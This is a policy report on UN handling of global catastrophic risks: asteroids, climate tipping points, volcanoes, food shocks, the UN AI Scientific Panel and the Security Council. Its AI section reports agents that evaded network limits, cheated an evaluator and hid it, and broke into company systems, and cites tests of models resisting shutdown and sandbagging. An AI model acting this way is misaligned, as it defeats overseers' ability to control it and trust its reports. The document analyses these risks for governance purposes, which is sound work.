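A telescope in Chile first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within weeks, three centres in the United States and Europe had separately calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Once all three agreed that the chance was above 1%, the network prepared a formal notification and issued it on 29 January 2025. The notification gave a 1.3% chance of impact and a size of 40 to 90 m. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a warning to all governments.

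The planning group met in Vienna a week later and considered the case, even though the asteroid might have been smaller than the group's 50 m threshold. It concluded that it was too early to act, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The odds of impact then rose to 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% by 21 February and reached 0.004% (1 in 26,000) on 23 February. On 24 February, IAWN told governments in its *Final Notification* (2025) that the asteroid posed no significant threat for the next century.

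It is normal for the estimated odds of an asteroid impact to rise and then fall sharply. Early observations leave a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. Each new measurement shortens the stretch, so as long as the Earth is still inside, it takes up a growing share and the odds rise. If the stretch shrinks until the Earth is outside it, the odds drop almost to zero.

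Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028. But the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in February 2026, when it was 4 billion times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. The observations almost doubled the period over which astronomers had tracked the asteroid, and NASA (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon too. It should pass more than 20,000 km away, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

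The warning procedure worked, but the case was fairly easy. Governments had almost eight years' notice, and the danger disappeared before anyone had to pay for a mission. The asteroid was about 60 m across, large enough to wreck a city but not to cause a global catastrophe. Deflection looks feasible. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes.

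In October 2025 the planning group had not yet settled the harder questions. It had only a draft study of failed deflections, which might move the impact point from one country to another, and a draft plan for responding to a credible threat. It was still collecting existing studies on the use of a nuclear device, which a 1963 treaty forbids states to explode in space.

The system also relies heavily on the United States government. NASA coordinates the network, runs one of the three calculation centres and pays for much of the searching. Rhodes and Kemp warned that the system needed a plan in case a major partner withdrew. During the government shutdown of October 2025, NASA was missing from the list of agencies represented at the planning group's meeting and sent recorded presentations instead.

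### How the climate panel treats extremes

The IPCC, whose creation the General Assembly endorsed in 1988, assesses published studies rather than doing its own research. Its authors state how likely a result is and how confident they are in it. Its sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Such changes include the loss of an ice sheet and the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat towards northern Europe.

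The assessment does cover bad outcomes. With very high emissions, it projects 3.3 to 5.7°C of warming by the end of the century. It projects that the Atlantic circulation will very likely weaken but, with medium confidence, will not collapse before 2100. In the high-emissions case, it projects up to about a metre of sea-level rise by 2100, but cannot rule out nearly 2 m because of uncertainty about ice sheets. It projects the risk from tipping points and similar large events becoming high somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming, and very high between 2.5 and 4°C, with low confidence in the second range.

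Most officials read only the summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Scientists write a draft, governments send comments, and delegates then meet the authors for a week or more. The chair puts each sentence on a screen and moves on when nobody objects. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text. Delegates can still get material removed from the summary. In 2014 they cut graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary.

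There is little evidence that this procedure has systematically weakened statements about extremes, although it easily could, because low-confidence findings are easy to challenge. The 2021 summary, for example, kept a plain statement that ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation cannot be ruled out and belong in any risk assessment.

The more serious criticism concerns what scientists study. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had neglected warming above 3°C and had hardly examined how it might lead to famine, war or the breakdown of states. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied the same year that extremes already received plenty of attention, because many studies used a very-high-emissions scenario that had become implausible. Kemp's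 group answered that moderate emissions could still produce extreme warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. Many studies examine crop yields or heat under extreme scenarios, but few follow the effects through trade, politics and conflict, which would largely determine the death toll. UNEP's central estimate in late 2025 was that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, but the outcome could be well above that.

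Governments have partly accepted the criticism. The outline they approved in 2025 for the IPCC's next report on physical science includes a full chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood events and tipping points, but they did not commission the special report on catastrophe. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the IPCC and the climate convention.

### A treaty built for gradual change

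The climate convention of 1992 aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, parties set their own targets, with the shared aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. They review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake".

Rhodes and Kemp found no mechanism in these agreements for responding quickly to an approaching tipping point or for recovering from an unforeseen climate catastrophe. In the Global Challenges Foundation report, Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo attributes this omission to the tools the negotiators chose. Temperature targets and carbon budgets suit gradual, predictable change, whereas crossing a tipping point can commit the world to losses that unfold over centuries. She argues that warm-water coral reefs have already reached their tipping point.

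Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that the convention's ordinary work is also its policy on extremes, because cutting emissions reduces the chance of every climate tipping point. That is true of prevention, but cutting emissions does not give any institution the job of watching for a tipping point, warning governments or planning for the aftermath.

The Global Challenges Foundation notes that a chance of asteroid impact just above 1% sets off a coordinated international response, while no comparable procedure exists for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. The foundation considers such a collapse far more likely and just as catastrophic.

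The comparison overstates the asteroid response. When 2024 YR4 had a 1% chance of hitting Earth, governments were notified, astronomers made more observations, and the decision was to wait. Asteroid specialists can also calculate odds from well-understood physics and agree on them within days. Climate models give different thresholds for the Atlantic circulation, which has been measured continuously only since 2004. Deflecting an asteroid would also leave every country's economy intact, while cutting emissions quickly would impose large costs on some.

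Even so, governments could copy the first step by asking a body such as the WMO to monitor agreed warning signs and notify every member state when one appears. This would cost little, although governments and scientists would probably argue over which signs to choose. Rhodes and Kemp also suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would promise in advance to step up action rapidly when a warning sign appeared. No such treaty exists. The parties to the Paris Agreement have struggled to promise enough action on the warming they already expect, so a binding promise about a less likely disaster would be even harder to get.

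### Eruptions and lost harvests

A super-eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Its sulphur would form a haze high in the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the planet for years. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, while globally catastrophic asteroid impacts occur once every several hundred thousand years. Asteroids have a UN-backed warning system, but Rhodes and Kemp found no global organisation with a mandate to manage volcanic risk.

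Smaller eruptions are a more immediate concern. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 and caused harvests to fail in Europe, North America and China the following year. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption on that scale this century at about one in six.

Most international work on volcanoes takes place in scientific networks. One linked 80 observatories in 33 countries when Rhodes and Kemp studied it. They found that many volcanoes lacked adequate monitoring and that countries used different alert levels. A shared database on volcanic unrest let contributors hold back new data for two years, while asteroid observers share theirs openly. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, mentioned super-eruptions in its programme on geological hazards but appeared to do no work on them. The main worldwide service is a set of nine centres that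 warn aircraft about ash.

One reason for the neglect is that nobody can stop an eruption, so governments have no equivalent of an asteroid deflection mission to plan. They could still prepare for the consequences. A large asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests across the world, so a single plan for feeding people would help with all three. Rhodes and Kemp point out that the specialised arrangements for these hazards leave such preparation to general disaster bodies, which they judged unlikely to be adequate.

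The UN's food agencies are set up for regional shortages. The Food and Agriculture Organization tracks harvests and prices, and the World Food Programme buys food where it is available and delivers it to people who are hungry. The programme reached more than 120 million people in 2024, while a global catastrophe could threaten the lives of 800 million or more. World grain stocks would last less than four months at normal consumption, and China holds about half of them.

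Governments could make a shortage worse by restricting food exports. Many did so in 2007 and 2008, and the price of rice roughly tripled even though the world had enough of it. The G20 group of large economies responded in 2011 with a system for sharing data on crops and stocks, and trade ministers agreed in 2022 not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian purposes. These measures would help in an ordinary price crisis, but they do not settle how countries would divide supplies, or switch to foods that need little sunlight, if harvests failed on several continents in the same year.

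### Failures that spread between systems

A moderate hazard can also do worldwide damage by hitting something that many countries depend on. In 2010, a modest eruption in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for six days. In 2021, Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole identified seven "pinch points" where fairly small eruptions could disrupt important shipping routes, undersea cables or centres of production. One is around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips.

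Military systems have the same weakness. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, another contributor to the Global Challenges Foundation report, describes how nuclear forces have become entangled with cyber and space systems. An attack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces might look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Diplomats mostly discuss nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and weapons in space in separate UN forums, and none of them is responsible for an escalation that involves all three.

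Other parts of the UN have worked on related risks without gaining authority over them. The UN's disaster office published Stauffer and colleagues' study of hazards that can escalate into catastrophes, and the Secretary-General proposed an Emergency Platform to bring governments and agencies together during a complex global shock.

### What the mapping found, and what has changed

Rhodes and Kemp completed their survey in 2019, and the 2024 version is a reprint. They examined eight hazards and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. For each they listed the main treaties, organisations and expert networks, then assessed what these covered, what was missing and what needed attention. They looked at whether rules were binding and enforceable, and which states had joined.

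They ranked the gaps by size but gave no scoring formula, so the ranking is a matter of expert judgement. They also acknowledged that they did not know on what basis to compare gaps across different risks. They described climate change as one of the best-covered risks, yet judged that the agreements had failed to steer the world away from dangerous warming. Their overview puts asteroids among the areas with more gaps than effective policy, although their detailed account found that detection and prevention worked well. The Dimorphos test and the 2024 YR4 warning have since strengthened the case that detection and prevention are effective. The main gaps were in preparing people for an impact, and those gaps remain.

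The other areas have changed unevenly:

| Hazard or driver | In place in 2019 | Missing in 2019 | Main changes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention | Plans for the aftermath | UN panel studying the effects; last US–Russian limits on long-range weapons expired |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Broad rules and disease surveillance | Weapons inspections; national capacity to contain outbreaks | Pandemic Agreement adopted but not in force |
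| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | Non-binding restrictions under the biodiversity treaty | Binding rules on research and use | Governments failed to agree a UN resolution in 2024 |
| Ecological collapse | Effective rules on ozone; weaker ones on biodiversity | Coherent rules on nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water and airborne particles | New biodiversity targets; high seas treaty in force |
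| Inequality | Exchange of tax information | Direct rules on gaps in wealth or income | Talks on a UN tax convention under way |

Rhodes and Kemp prioritized general preparedness over prediction for risks that nobody has yet identified, because preparedness would also help with known dangers. They found that AI had voluntary principles and active expert groups, but no international rules on building systems with roughly human abilities. Governments have since created two UN institutions for AI, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue that first met in July 2026.

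## Artificial intelligence: the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Outside experts proposed a UN scientific panel on AI in September 2024. The General Assembly created one in August 2025, and the panel published its first report in July 2026. This is fast by UN standards, and governments could agree quickly partly because they gave the panel and the Global Dialogue little power. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can require a company or state to do anything.

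### From proposal to panel

Guterres began by appointing the High-level Advisory Body on AI on his own authority in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, and served in a personal capacity. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Their first request was for a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). They also wanted a regular dialogue among governments, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the Secretariat. They did not propose an agency with powers to inspect AI developers, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

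The advisers argued that most of the world had no say in how AI is governed. They counted 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that took part in none of seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN.

Three days later, on 22 September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that forms part of the Pact for the Future. In it they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but left the details to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led. Those talks produced resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the AI Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

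The consensus ended in February 2026, when Guterres proposed 40 members for the AI Panel from more than 2,600 candidates and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. An American diplomat called the AI Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two years earlier, under President Biden, the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

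### How the AI Panel works

Candidates applied through an open call. Under the resolution, no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The 40 members serve for three years and come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They include an Iranian, an Israeli and a Russian. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

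In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes how it protects its independence. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. The United Nations University employs three drafting assistants, who answer to the members on substance. Members need only broadly agree on the text, and nobody has to endorse every point. Neither the UN nor governments approve it. In this respect, the AI Panel resembles the panel on nuclear war more than the IPCC.

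The AI Panel is less financially independent. The UN's technology office coordinates its secretariat, but the panel's work also relied on voluntary contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without these contributions.

The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. At the launch on 1 July 2026, a reporter asked why the members had not said whether an international body should examine new AI models before their release. The American government had just let Anthropic restore two advanced models that it had forced the company to withdraw. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa said that omitting recommendations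 made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. For the same reason, the members cannot endorse proposals such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

The members have not kept strictly to this rule. They write that AI agents are a change that "demands action". They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, a judgement that favours the UN, their host organisation.

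A more serious limit is that Resolution 79/325 confines the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, so neither can take up autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command. The members concluded that they also had to leave out chemical and biological misuse where it falls in the military domain. The excluded topics include some of the more plausible ways AI could contribute to deaths on a global scale.

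The Panel's members send each annual report to every government and present it at the Global Dialogue. Between reports they can issue short thematic briefs, and the co-chairs can hold discussions with the General Assembly up to twice a year. Other UN bodies can also invite Panel members to meetings, as when Bengio attended the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026.

### What the preliminary report says about catastrophe

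The members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half. Their main statement on catastrophe is that the gap between fast-improving AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They do not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such an outcome is. They describe two main ways a catastrophe could happen. People with little expertise could use AI to do great damage, or people could lose control of highly autonomous AI systems.

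There is strong evidence that AI capabilities are improving quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The AI Panel also cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The figures run only to May 2026, which Ressa told reporters already felt like a while ago.

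The best evidence about deliberate misuse comes from cybersecurity. Within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets of data. With help from such models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These projects were defensive and the flaws were fixed, but an attacker with the same model could have exploited them.

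The evidence on biology is much weaker. The members write that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens. But they list this among the subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because researchers poorly understand how large the risk is and what conditions could lead to a deliberate pandemic. An engineered pandemic is one of the clearest ways that misuse of AI could kill 10% of humanity.

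The members rely mainly on experiments when they discuss loss of control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Other studies found that models can often detect when they are being tested and can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. These results weaken the usual argument that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests. They don't establish how often models would behave in these ways in ordinary use, since researchers often set up the situations to provoke the behaviour.

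Better evidence is hard to get because AI companies hold most of it. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. The AI Panel reviews existing research and cannot demand more. Its members call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

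Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people who must broadly agree tend to leave out the most contested claims, so the statement on catastrophe is probably milder than what Bengio, who has warned about loss of control for years, would have written alone. Their agreement makes the statement more useful to governments, because a diplomat can cite it as a position that scientists from China, Russia and the United States were all willing to publish.

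### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. In the opening plenary, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a speaker emphasised AI's contribution to development and called for scientific evidence and "tangible alliances".

UN News (2026) reported that Guterres had told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know." The format of the Dialogue gave them little scope to act on that knowledge. Under resolution 79/325, its outcome is a summary by the co-chairs, and governments do not negotiate the text. The meeting could therefore record views and show where they overlapped, but it could not commit any government to a safety test, a limit or a reporting system.

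When reporters pressed Ressa on the lack of recommendations, she said that measures would be prescribed in Geneva, where states take part. But the AI Panel is not allowed to recommend measures, and the Global Dialogue does not adopt them. A government that wants international rules still has to sponsor a resolution or start treaty talks, as Malta did for the climate.

Defenders of the arrangement can cite the same precedent, since the IPCC does not prescribe policy either and treaty talks still followed its first assessment. But in that case the Assembly had asked from the start for a review of a possible convention. Resolution 79/325 does not mention a future AI treaty, and the most important AI power opposes a UN role in governing AI.

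The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, with the next annual report as its starting point, according to the web page for the AI Panel's *Preliminary Report*. The Panel's members have also said they will take on new tasks that member states set. A government could ask for work on the warning signs of a loss of control, for example.

### The summer 2026 incident and the first thematic brief

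In July 2026 the members listed possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Loss of control was not on the list, but they chose it for the first brief after an incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

The incident involved AI agents, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes as software that can carry out tasks independently for a user. OpenAI was training agents in cybersecurity and testing their skills. A summary of the AI Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists what they did between May and July:

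- got around restrictions on their network access
- communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate
- cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it
- compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets

No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American. The company had found no evidence of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners or customers.

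The AI Panel published an advance unedited version of its brief on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The Panel's members used the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research, but did not investigate the incident themselves.

They define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the AI Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

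Bengio said all three conditions were present that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents cheated the evaluator, which OpenAI had not intended; they had the skills to break into computer systems; and the barriers around them had gaps. The members trace the misaligned goals to training, in which developers reward a system for good results. A system may learn to collect the reward without doing the intended task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the process that assigns the reward (reward tampering).

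The AI Panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The graver concern is that present training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Safeguards that work today might then fail against agents that can understand and plan around them. The Panel's members conclude that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents.

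They also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a term the UN normally uses for threats to peace. Their reasons are that a failure at one company can spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. They present incident reporting, independent scrutiny and other practices from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but do not recommend any of them.

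In the brief, the members do not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and they report that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible. They add that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

That caution is justified. The case is mixed by the AI Panel's definition, because the agents escaped their constraints for a time but people stopped them. OpenAI was also training them to hack, so their behaviour is little evidence of how an office assistant would act. But companies routinely run such tests on powerful models, and a failure during safety testing is serious. The incident is good evidence that the three conditions can occur together outside an experiment, though it is weak evidence of how much worse the next case might be.

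### Misalignment or negligence?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the brief's whole approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed a scientific panel. The three researchers argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. In their account, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that calling this misalignment moves the blame from the company to the model.

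Tucker and colleagues also object to the language. The AI Panel's members say that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere they write that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues regard the agents' written reasoning only as plausible text that reflects training data and context, and they warn against reading motives into it.

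They are right about the language, but this does not settle what caused the incident. An agent that conceals what it has done is a problem for overseers whether or not it has anything like an intention. The two explanations are also compatible. OpenAI chose the training, the test and the barriers, and the AI Panel itself attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". Better security could have contained these agents without changing the behaviour they had learned in training.

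The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want governments to rely on corporate liability, which already exists and doesn't require anyone to accept a contested account of catastrophe. The members of the AI Panel also discuss liability, but note that it is hard to prove what caused the harm, decide what counts as reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one company. The last difficulty is decisive for global catastrophes, because although a court could make OpenAI pay for a breach like this one, no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people. Liability could still make companies more careful beforehand, so governments have reason to use it alongside other controls.

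### The human rights chief, UNESCO and the telecommunication union

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also issued a public warning about AI and wrote directly to AI companies. He did not need a new resolution, because the General Assembly gave the High Commissioner a general mandate in 1993 to promote and protect all human rights. He can therefore respond to events faster than most UN bodies and take policy positions that the AI Panel cannot. In 2021 his predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threatened human rights.

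Türk has no power over companies. His office relies on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which governments endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which are not law, companies should identify the harm they might do to people, prevent it and provide remedies. A letter from the High Commissioner can embarrass a company or give its critics something to cite. For catastrophic risk, such a letter is probably most useful for bringing the right to life into a discussion that otherwise concerns engineering and competition between states.

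Two specialised agencies do much of the practical work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications, runs an annual summit in Geneva on the beneficial uses of AI, and the first Global Dialogue took place alongside it. UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, is the most widely accepted set of principles, and UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are to apply it. Both agencies helped the UN's technology office review candidates for the AI Panel and coordinate the Dialogue, and their staff served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report. Neither agency specialises in extreme risks or inspects AI developers.

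### Objections to the AI Panel

The most obvious complaint about the AI Panel is that it duplicates existing work. Governments at a British summit in November 2023 agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs.

| | AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI summit at Bletchley Park, 2023 |
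| Governments involved | All UN members | About 30 countries and the European Union |
| Authors | 40 members with three-year terms | About 100 experts under one chair |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Main reports so far | July 2026 | January 2025 and February 2026 |

On catastrophic risk, the AI Panel's work overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report. The Panel cites the report on the evidence dilemma, on alignment risks and for the point that assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill. The Panel's work also overlaps with earlier work inside the UN. A brief by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, available on the United Nations University website, had already warned that deception by AI could lead to loss of control and pose significant global risks.

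The members reply that other assessments are limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity, and that their panel is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI scientifically on a regular basis. This fairly answers the charge of duplication, but it concerns the audience more than the science. A diplomat from a country outside the Bletchley process has more reason to use a report that the whole Assembly commissioned. The preliminary report added little new analysis of catastrophic risk. The September brief added more because it applied the research to a real incident within about two months.

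Others think the AI Panel's subject is too broad. The preliminary report covers seven fields, from farming and employment to children's rights and endangered languages. Loss of control takes up a few pages, though readers could still find them. *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Standard, opens with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm.

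The Panel's broad scope has a political purpose. Many governments care more about whether AI works in their languages, who owns the computing power and what happens to jobs than about an American company losing control of its AI. They would have had less reason to vote for a body that dealt only with extreme risks. However, 40 part-time experts cannot follow every subject closely. Thematic briefs reduce the problem, but a brief on child safety or financial markets takes time that could go to catastrophic risk.

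The last objections concern the members themselves. Because the Assembly appoints them, governments can treat a scientific choice as a diplomatic one, as the American vote against the whole list shows. Some members also have positions of their own. Ressa announced the red lines campaign, which seeks binding limits on AI, at the UN in September 2025, and several members work for technology companies, including Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Tucker and colleagues complain of "structural opacity". *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

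The resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts, and the AI Panel publishes the names of its members, donors and support staff. Ressa answered the charge of politics by saying that national differences had not been the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. The September brief does not appear to favour OpenAI, since it presents an incident at the company as a warning about loss of control. But the Panel depends on its reputation because it has no power to compel anyone, and its rules deal more thoroughly with pressure from governments than with financial influence. Steady funding from assessed contributions would help, although it would require agreement in the Assembly's budget committee, where the United States also has a seat.

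## What the Security Council can do

In September 2026, Bengio took his warning about AI agents to the Security Council, the one UN body that can order every government to act. The Council has seldom given such orders about a global catastrophic risk. It has acted most readily when the permanent members shared a fear and the burden fell mainly on other states, and it has discussed most other dangers without ordering action.

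### From an informal meeting to a binding order

Council members can take up a subject in several ways, which differ in how much agreement they need:

| Instrument | Agreement needed | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Informal meeting | A member willing to host | Discussion outside the official record |
| Briefing | No objection to the agenda, or nine votes | A record of what invited experts and Council members said |
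| Open debate | Same as a briefing | The same record, plus statements by other UN members |
| Presidential statement | All 15 members | An agreed position that binds nobody |
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Recommendations or binding orders |

The best-known informal format is the Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who held the first one in 1992. The host can invite anyone, so it is the easiest way for scientists and campaigners to reach Council members. A presidential statement can be harder to get than a resolution because it needs the consent of every member, including elected members, who have no veto. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years in September 2026, after reportedly tense talks over its wording on new technology and particular groups.

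Before it imposes sanctions or authorises force, the Council must find under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council decides by vote what counts as one. The choice of verb matters in Council resolutions, as it does in Assembly texts, because "decides that all states shall" creates a duty and "urges" does not.

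### One month in the chair

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. An elected member serves for two years, so it presides once or twice. The president plans the month's meetings, writes a paper setting out the questions for discussion and proposes the outside speakers. Most presidents also choose a subject for a "signature event", chaired by a minister or head of government.

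Permanent members cannot veto a meeting, because votes on the agenda are procedural. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border and lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions.

A small country that holds the Security Council presidency can raise a risk that a great power would rather not discuss. Latvia held the presidency for the first time in November 2026 and made new technologies one of its two priorities (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council*, 2026). However, each presidency lasts only a month, and the next president may have no interest in the subject.

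### Weapons of mass destruction: resolution 1540

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons restricted states but did little to address private smuggling networks or terrorist groups. The United States wanted the Council to close that gap. On 28 April 2004 all 15 members voted for resolution 1540, which is binding under Chapter VII.

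Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. Every state must also pass and enforce laws against non-state actors' attempts to obtain these weapons, secure the relevant materials, and control its borders and exports. A committee of the Council's members collects national reports and matches countries that need help with others that offer it. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

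Most Council orders concern a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1540 set general rules with no end date, as a treaty does, but states could not choose whether to join. The Council had done this once before, with a resolution on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. India, which had no Council seat in 2004, shared the aim but said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan, which had a seat, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee non-proliferation. It voted in favour after the sponsors made changes, including an assurance that the text would not alter states' rights under existing treaties.

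Supporters replied that a new treaty would take years and would not bind states that declined to join, which might be the ones a smuggler would choose. This is a good argument for Council action when the gap is narrow and urgent, but a weaker one when the subject is broad and governments disagree, because 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote in the Council. Compliance is also a problem, because the committee cannot punish anyone and a state that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to spend money on carrying it out. Many governments still lack some of the required laws.

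### Ebola and COVID-19

By September 2014 Ebola was spreading fast in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, whose governments were asking for help. The United States, which then held the Council's presidency, called an emergency meeting. On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, with about 130 countries as co-sponsors, a record at the time. The Council declared the extent of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had said this of a disease.

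The resolution urged, but did not order, governments to send medical staff and supplies and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries. The Secretary-General set up the UN's first emergency health mission at the same time. The vote probably helped bring in money and staff, though the United States and others had already begun to send them. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

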